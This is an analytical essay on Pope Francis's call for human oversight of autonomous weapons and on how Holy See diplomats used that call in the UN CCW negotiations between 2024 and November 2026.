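Francis doesn't define his three adjectives, but Putzer had explained each one in 2021. "Adequate" supervision preserves ethical principles and ensures that people use the weapon in compliance with international humanitarian law. "Meaningful" supervision keeps the human person as the point of reference in research, development and use, even where no specific law applies. "Consistent" supervision ensures that the weapon can never contradict the main purpose the human authority has set for it.

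Suppose one munition circles over an area, detects the signals of a particular air-defence radar and dives at the source. Another circles the same area with a camera and attacks people who fit a profile, such as adults carrying something shaped like a rifle. Both would probably count as autonomous weapons under the draft characterisation in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025). The draft covers such weapons even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand and even if they damage only objects.

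With the radar munition, the commander can make most of the judgments before launch. Only armed forces use that type of radar, and the commander can choose an area and time with few civilians. The main danger is that the situation changes, for example because the enemy parks the radar next to a school. Adequate oversight would therefore require a short flight over a small area, or a link that lets an operator call off the attack.

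With the other munition, the commander can't judge the targets in advance, because whether an attack is lawful depends on what each person is doing at the time. The man with the rifle may be a shepherd guarding his flock or a soldier trying to surrender. A better camera would help distinguish a rifle from a stick, but it would help less in judging the man's intentions. The munition also treats people as sets of data, which Francis rejects in section 5 when he discusses surveillance and social credit. He doesn't extend that objection to weapons, though it applies to them at least as well. An operator could solve the problem by examining and approving each target, but then the weapon would no longer be autonomous.

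The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a similar position. Its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* suggests that the type of target may be the most important factor, and that ethical concern is most acute when weapons target people directly. In *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*, Maurer (2021) accordingly asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to target humans, and to regulate the rest strictly. By November 2026 the Holy See was also asking for a ban on autonomous weapons that choose people as targets, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

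The Holy See's 2016 test was stricter, and even the radar munition might fail it. As Mauri summarises it, a human supervisor must at least be able to call off the attack, the operator must know all the weapon's possible courses of action well, and the environment must be "perfectly circumscribed and known". Few battlefields meet that last condition. The Holy See also treated a supervised weapon as autonomous if it acted too fast for the supervisor to respond.

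Francis asks for oversight of "weapon systems" in general, so his request also covers weapons that are only partly autonomous. This matters because, as Enemark explains in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, AI can reduce human control to an unacceptable level without taking over every function of a weapon. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each human target on a computer's list is formally in charge, but it would be hard to call this oversight meaningful.

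### Does the argument depend on what AI can do?

AI systems can do far more in December 2026 than they could when Francis called them "fragmentary", and the description now fits them poorly. His argument about weapons doesn't depend on it. In section 6 he says that a machine, "as 'intelligent' as it may be, remains a machine", which allows for any amount of progress. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, separates skill from moral agency even more clearly in *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Pietro Parolin*, where he says that machines lack moral judgement yet can perform military functions "with deadly efficiency".

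The second premise, however, can be read as a claim about skill, that no program can reach the right moral verdict, or as a claim about agency, that reaching the right verdict is not the same as judging. Better AI could refute the first claim, but no test of performance could refute the second. The agency reading better fits the rest of the passage and Tomasi's reply to the ethical governor, in which he set aside whether the software would work.

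The Holy See has also used arguments from skill. In an August 2021 statement quoted in National Catholic Reporter's *'Killer robots' pose threat to innocent civilians*, it warned that a self-learning weapon might "deviate" into attacking non-combatants to maximise efficiency. Mauri calls such objections inevitably temporary because they no longer apply once machines perform as well as people. They are also the objections most likely to persuade a general, who has practical reasons to avoid an unpredictable weapon. The argument from agency will last longer, but a general can accept that a machine is not a moral agent without seeing this as a reason not to use it.

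Francis doesn't give enough support in section 6 for the word "never" in the first premise. Better performance wouldn't make a weapon a responsible subject, but somebody might one day build a machine that understood what it was doing and cared about it. Francis would still deny that such a machine was a responsible subject, for religious reasons. He opens the message with the belief that God made human beings in his image and gave them their intelligence. A reader who doesn't share that belief can still accept the premise for existing and expected weapons, which is all that the case for oversight requires.

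### From oversight to a ban

Six months after the message, on 14 June 2024, Francis spoke to the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, at Borgo Egnazia in Italy. Francis (2024), in *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, called it urgent to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use". He said the ban starts from a commitment to "ever greater and proper human control". In the message, he had asked only for human control. Other parts of the address cite the message in footnotes, but the paragraph on weapons doesn't.

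He also stated the argument about agency more clearly. A machine can make a *choice*, a technical selection among possibilities based on defined criteria or statistical inference. Only a human being can make a *decision*, which requires practical evaluation and practical wisdom, which Greek philosophers called *phronesis*. He added later in the address that an ethical decision takes account of the outcomes, the values at stake, and the resulting duties. So the radar munition chooses which signal to follow, but an officer has to decide whether destroying the radar is worth the danger to people nearby. Parts of the address have dated, including the claim that generative AI develops no new analyses or concepts, but the distinction doesn't rely on that claim.

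Francis ended the passage by saying that no machine should ever "choose to take the life of a human being". By his own definitions, "choose" makes this a stricter ban than "decide" would. It rules out a munition that picks people by profile, even if an officer carefully decided to launch it. A munition that targets radars is a borderline case, since it chooses a radar and not a person, although the crew may die.

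Francis didn't explain why he had moved from oversight to a ban, but his next remark suggests a reason. He said that neither users nor programmers will fully control the good use of advanced AI. If that is true of weapons, an overseer can't guarantee that they will be used well, and a ban looks safer.

The Vatican combined the message with Francis's G7 speech in *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence that its departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued on 28 January 2025. The note quotes the message on the "cold and detached" approach to war, and adds that weapons which make war easier conflict with the principle that it must be a last resort. It then quotes Francis's phrase about the "unique human capacity for moral judgment" to explain why autonomous weapons are a grave concern, followed immediately by his G7 call for a prohibition. In the message, Francis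 had used that premise to argue only for oversight. Someone who knows the message only through the note could easily think he had called for the ban there.

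## How Holy See diplomats in Geneva used the message, 2024 to 2026

Holy See diplomats in Geneva began quoting the message within three months of its publication but soon turned to stronger papal texts. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero cited it by name to the GGE in March 2024, and by August he was citing the G7 address in which Francis called for a ban. His colleagues still used sentences from its section on weapons in 2025 and 2026, but by November 2026 they relied mainly on an encyclical by Francis's successor, Leo XIV.

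Ambassadors in Geneva first heard about the message on 31 January 2024, when the Holy See's mission held its annual World Day of Peace gathering, with prayers in the UN's six official languages. Wells (2024), in *Holy See Mission celebrates World Day of Peace in Geneva*, reports that Cardinal Miguel Ángel Ayuso Guixot, who led the Vatican's work with other religions, spoke about the message and the need for an ethical framework for technology. Wells mentions no discussion of weapons or requests to governments.

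### The GGE in 2024

The GGE's March session was the first after the message. According to *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024), Balestrero quoted Francis's statement that research on autonomous weapons is "a cause for grave ethical concern". He also drew on the message's remark that nobody can escape "serious ethical questions related to the armaments sector", and its premise that autonomous weapons are not morally responsible subjects. He added that machines are "objects and not subjects", so nobody can hold them accountable.

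Balestrero then asked the GGE to prioritize discussing the prohibition and regulation of autonomous weapons. Francis had not mentioned prohibition in the message. Balestrero used the Pope's reasons to support a request that Holy See diplomats had been making for years.

On 26 August, ten weeks after the G7 address, Balestrero opened his speech with the address's call for a ban. Three of his five footnotes cite the address, the others cite the Holy See's 2021 working paper and *Laudato Si'*, and none cites the message. He asked for "a solid legally binding instrument" and, until states had agreed on one, an immediate moratorium on developing and using the weapons. He probably switched from the message to the address because Francis had called for a ban in the address but only for oversight in the message.

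He also supported the chair's plan to identify which systems are wholly or partly incompatible with international humanitarian law, so that states could prohibit or restrict them accordingly. He liked the draft text's references to "appropriate control" and "human judgement" but wanted clearer definitions. He asked the GGE to keep human dignity and ethics at the centre of its work, pointing to a conference in Vienna that April as a sign of a growing "conscience publique".

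The French phrase seems to allude to the Martens clause, which has been part of the law of war since 1899. Under this clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people where no treaty does. Lawyers disagree about how much force the clause has on its own, but the Holy See can use it to present a moral objection as having some legal weight.

### Who was quoting whom?

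Holy See diplomats had used some of the message's sentences before Francis did. On 26 September 2023 Archbishop Gallagher told the UN General Assembly that it was "imperative to ensure adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems", as The Star reported. Francis published the same words eleven weeks later. Putzer had said "supervision" rather than "oversight" in a 2021 speech, which Zengarini quotes.

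The premise about moral judgement also predates the message. In 2021 the Holy See's ambassador in Geneva was already describing a "unique human capacity for moral judgment and ethical decision-making" that nobody could program into a machine, according to National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*. This is not very surprising, since the Vatican's Secretariat of State employs the diplomats and also helps to prepare papal texts. The message mostly added a pope's authority to what the diplomats were already saying, so finding these phrases in a later speech doesn't prove that the speaker took them from the message.

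Francis's sentence about remote warfare is a better clue that diplomats were drawing on the message. The Holy See Mission in New York used it in April 2024 and credited the message in a footnote. Holy See diplomats in Geneva used it twice more, both times at the Conference on Disarmament.

### The Conference on Disarmament, 2025 and 2026

Archbishop Gallagher spoke in Geneva on 26 February 2025, mainly about nuclear weapons. Lubov (2025), in *Archbishop Gallagher*, quotes him repeating the message's whole sentence on remote control, which ends with the "even more cold and detached approach to the immense tragedy of war". Lubov doesn't mention the message. Gallagher also said that autonomous weapons are a cause for "grave ethical concern" because they lack the human capacity for moral judgement. Both parts of that statement come from the message, but *Antiqua et nova*, issued four weeks earlier,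 combines them in the same way, so he may well have been quoting the message at second hand.

In Lubov's account, Gallagher urged the nuclear powers to negotiate reductions in their stockpiles and recalled Francis's proposal to spend part of the world's military budgets on a fund against hunger. He made no specific request about autonomous weapons.

On 25 February 2026, Monsignor Daniel Pacho, who handles multilateral affairs at the Secretariat of State, said that when autonomous weapons "become" the combatants, human moral judgement disappears, "as does the burden of responsibility". That phrase and "cold and detached", which he also used, come from Francis's sentence on remote warfare. Pacho asked states to keep human control and judgement in the use of force and to establish a moratorium immediately, according to Crux (2026), which doesn't say whether he named the message.

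The request was unlikely to succeed. A month earlier, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told the armed forces to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy into military planning". The Conference on Disarmament, where the request was made, was too deadlocked to agree on a moratorium, as Gallagher and Pacho had both complained.

In New York, by contrast, Archbishop Gabriele Caccia cited section 8 of the message, which contains the treaty request, in a footnote to a speech of 7 April 2025 (Caccia (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia*). He used it to support a legal framework for emerging technologies and their "increasing weaponization", although Francis doesn't mention weapons in that section.

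On 22 May 2025 the Holy See's New York mission also supported a binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, the deadline proposed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres (Holy See, 2025). In October the Holy See (2025) compared such weapons with land mines, which anyone can set off by accident, and said the "same concern applies" to every weapon that works without meaningful human control.

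### The GGE's report of September 2026

Diplomats had fewer chances to make general statements about ethics once the autonomous weapons talks turned to drafting. The annual meeting of CCW parties in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. For the GGE session of March 2026, the chair planned to go straight to the text (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

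The Holy See also stayed out of at least one of the coalitions that formed around the text. A joint paper on the GGE's work, published by the United Nations (2025), lists 44 states, including all seven that proposed treaty negotiations a year later, but not the Holy See.

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* contains an automatic transcript of the debate. The report gives a working description of lethal autonomous weapons, requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that their use complies with the law, and includes measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. The ICRC's delegate welcomed the report's statement that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

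The report's final text met only some of the requests Balestrero made in August 2024. It kept control and human judgement, with some explanation of how people exercise them. But it dropped the references to ethics, which Ireland and Cuba regretted, and Panama listed ethical considerations among the report's gaps. It also dropped requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable and traceable. Austria's delegate blamed "a few delegations" for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute.

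In the same debate, delegates of 26 states besides the chair spoke about autonomous weapons that morning, and none mentioned Francis, Leo or any papal text. The Holy See didn't speak. Cuba's delegate came closest to the Holy See's language, saying that no algorithm, however sophisticated, can replace the legal and ethical obligations of states and individuals. But Cuba credited nobody, and many opponents of these weapons say much the same thing. Even states that wanted the same outcome as the Holy See argued from humanitarian law and the speed of technological change. Several cited a joint appeal by Guterres and the president of the ICRC. Other delegations may have cited the message elsewhere.

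### Pope Leo's appeal and the working paper

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica humanitas* in May 2026. In paragraph 198 he writes, "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable". The American bishops opened *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026) with that line. Leo also criticises a new arms race, which he attributes partly to economic and political interests opposed to peace.

On 30 October, two weeks before the Review Conference, Leo spoke at an AI conference in the Vatican, according to Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*. He said AI must be "disarmed" and encouraged the governments meeting in Geneva "to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, reports that he recalled Francis's words to the G7.

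Leo asked for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. These adjectives replaced the three that Francis had taken from his diplomats. They put more emphasis on the overseer, who has to understand what is happening and answer for it. An officer who approves targets from a list every few seconds would fail the requirement to be informed, however "meaningful" is defined.

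The Holy See's working paper for the Review Conference, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, uses almost the same wording. It calls for life-and-death decisions to stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", according to Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026). "Informed" and "self-aware" may both translate the Italian word *consapevole*. The paper is dated 19 November, the fourth day of the five-day conference, which left little time for it to change anyone's position.

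The paper proposes an immediate moratorium while states negotiate a binding two-tier instrument, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The prohibition would cover weapons aimed at people and any whose use "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

Read literally, the second half of that prohibition is stricter than humanitarian law, which allows an attack that will probably kill some civilians if the expected harm isn't excessive compared with the military advantage. The Holy See's wording would forbid an autonomous weapon in many cases where the law would let a pilot attack. InfoVaticana's Spanish summary extends the prohibition to weapons that *can* cause accidental casualties, which would cover practically any weapon. The English wording could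 allow a radar-hunting munition over an empty desert, although it is unclear whether the deaths of the radar's crew would count as accidental.

Much of the paper's moral argument also appears in the message: machines "can make only calculations", while moral judgement also takes conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of others as people. But the paper adds two points that Francis didn't make there. One is that AI makes war more impersonal by "reducing victims to data". Francis had objected in the message to treating people as data, but he didn't apply that objection to weapons.

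The other new point is that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could cause rapid escalation. If two countries' automatic defences each classified the other's reaction as an attack, they could be exchanging fire before any officer understood why. This argument doesn't depend on any view of moral agency, so it may persuade a general more than the rest of the paper does.

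The paper also revives Putzer's 2021 proposal for an International Organization for Artificial Intelligence. InfoVaticana says the organisation would oversee the development of these systems, a broader role than the exchange of knowledge Putzer described. It also notes that the paper does not address the debate about whether any war can be just. Cardinal Czerny had said that same week that Leo considered just war theory outdated. The Holy See kept to humanitarian law, which applies to both sides regardless of who is in the right, and so avoided asking governments to settle that question first.

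InfoVaticana says the paper relies on Leo and *Magnifica humanitas*, and mentions Francis's G7 request as background. Neither InfoVaticana nor the two English-language reports mention the 2024 message.

### The result of 21 November 2026

The Review Conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, after all-night negotiations. It told states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The chair, Julien Thöni, said drafting would take place over the next two years (The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026)).

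This goes beyond the 2023 mandate, which covered only "elements" of an instrument, but states moved no further on legal force. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty. Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. None of these reports mentions a moratorium.

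Most of the 128 parties wanted more. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. The Guardian reported that more than 100 states favoured new law, while The Brussels Times reported that nearly 100 backed negotiations on a binding ban. The figures may differ because the newspapers described slightly different positions. Either number would be a comfortable majority, but the body does not decide by vote.

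According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Russia did most to prevent negotiations. Its delegate had given the reasons in September, saying that existing humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for adding preventive restrictions or prohibitions. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. He called human control an important means of complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

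Russia could therefore accept much of what Francis asked for in section 6 of the message. He called for human oversight of weapons without saying who should define it or which law should require it. The dispute in Geneva was about those two questions, and the Holy See's diplomats found the G7 address and their own earlier proposals more useful than the message on both.

The United States was less direct. In September its delegate said that the GGE needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review a weapon they have modified. The delegate wanted a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice, but didn't argue against a treaty. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to American as well as Russian opposition, whereas the Associated Press report on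 ABC News attributes most of the obstruction to Russia.

Supporters of a treaty answered the American argument. The ICRC's delegate said states could resolve the outstanding issues during negotiations and shouldn't use them as a reason for delay. Austria's delegate doubted that another round of discussion would settle anything, and warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. Norway's delegate pointed out that the CCW's negotiating mandates on explosive remnants of war, in the early 2000s, had provided for meetings of technical experts alongside the negotiations. Those negotiations produced a binding protocol in 2003.

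They had a weaker answer to Singapore, whose delegate said a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. The Philippines' delegate, who spoke just before, had insisted the subject concerns everyone, not just the great military powers, but wide participation doesn't help much if those powers refuse to join. The new mandate keeps them in the talks, but any of them can still block the text in 2028.
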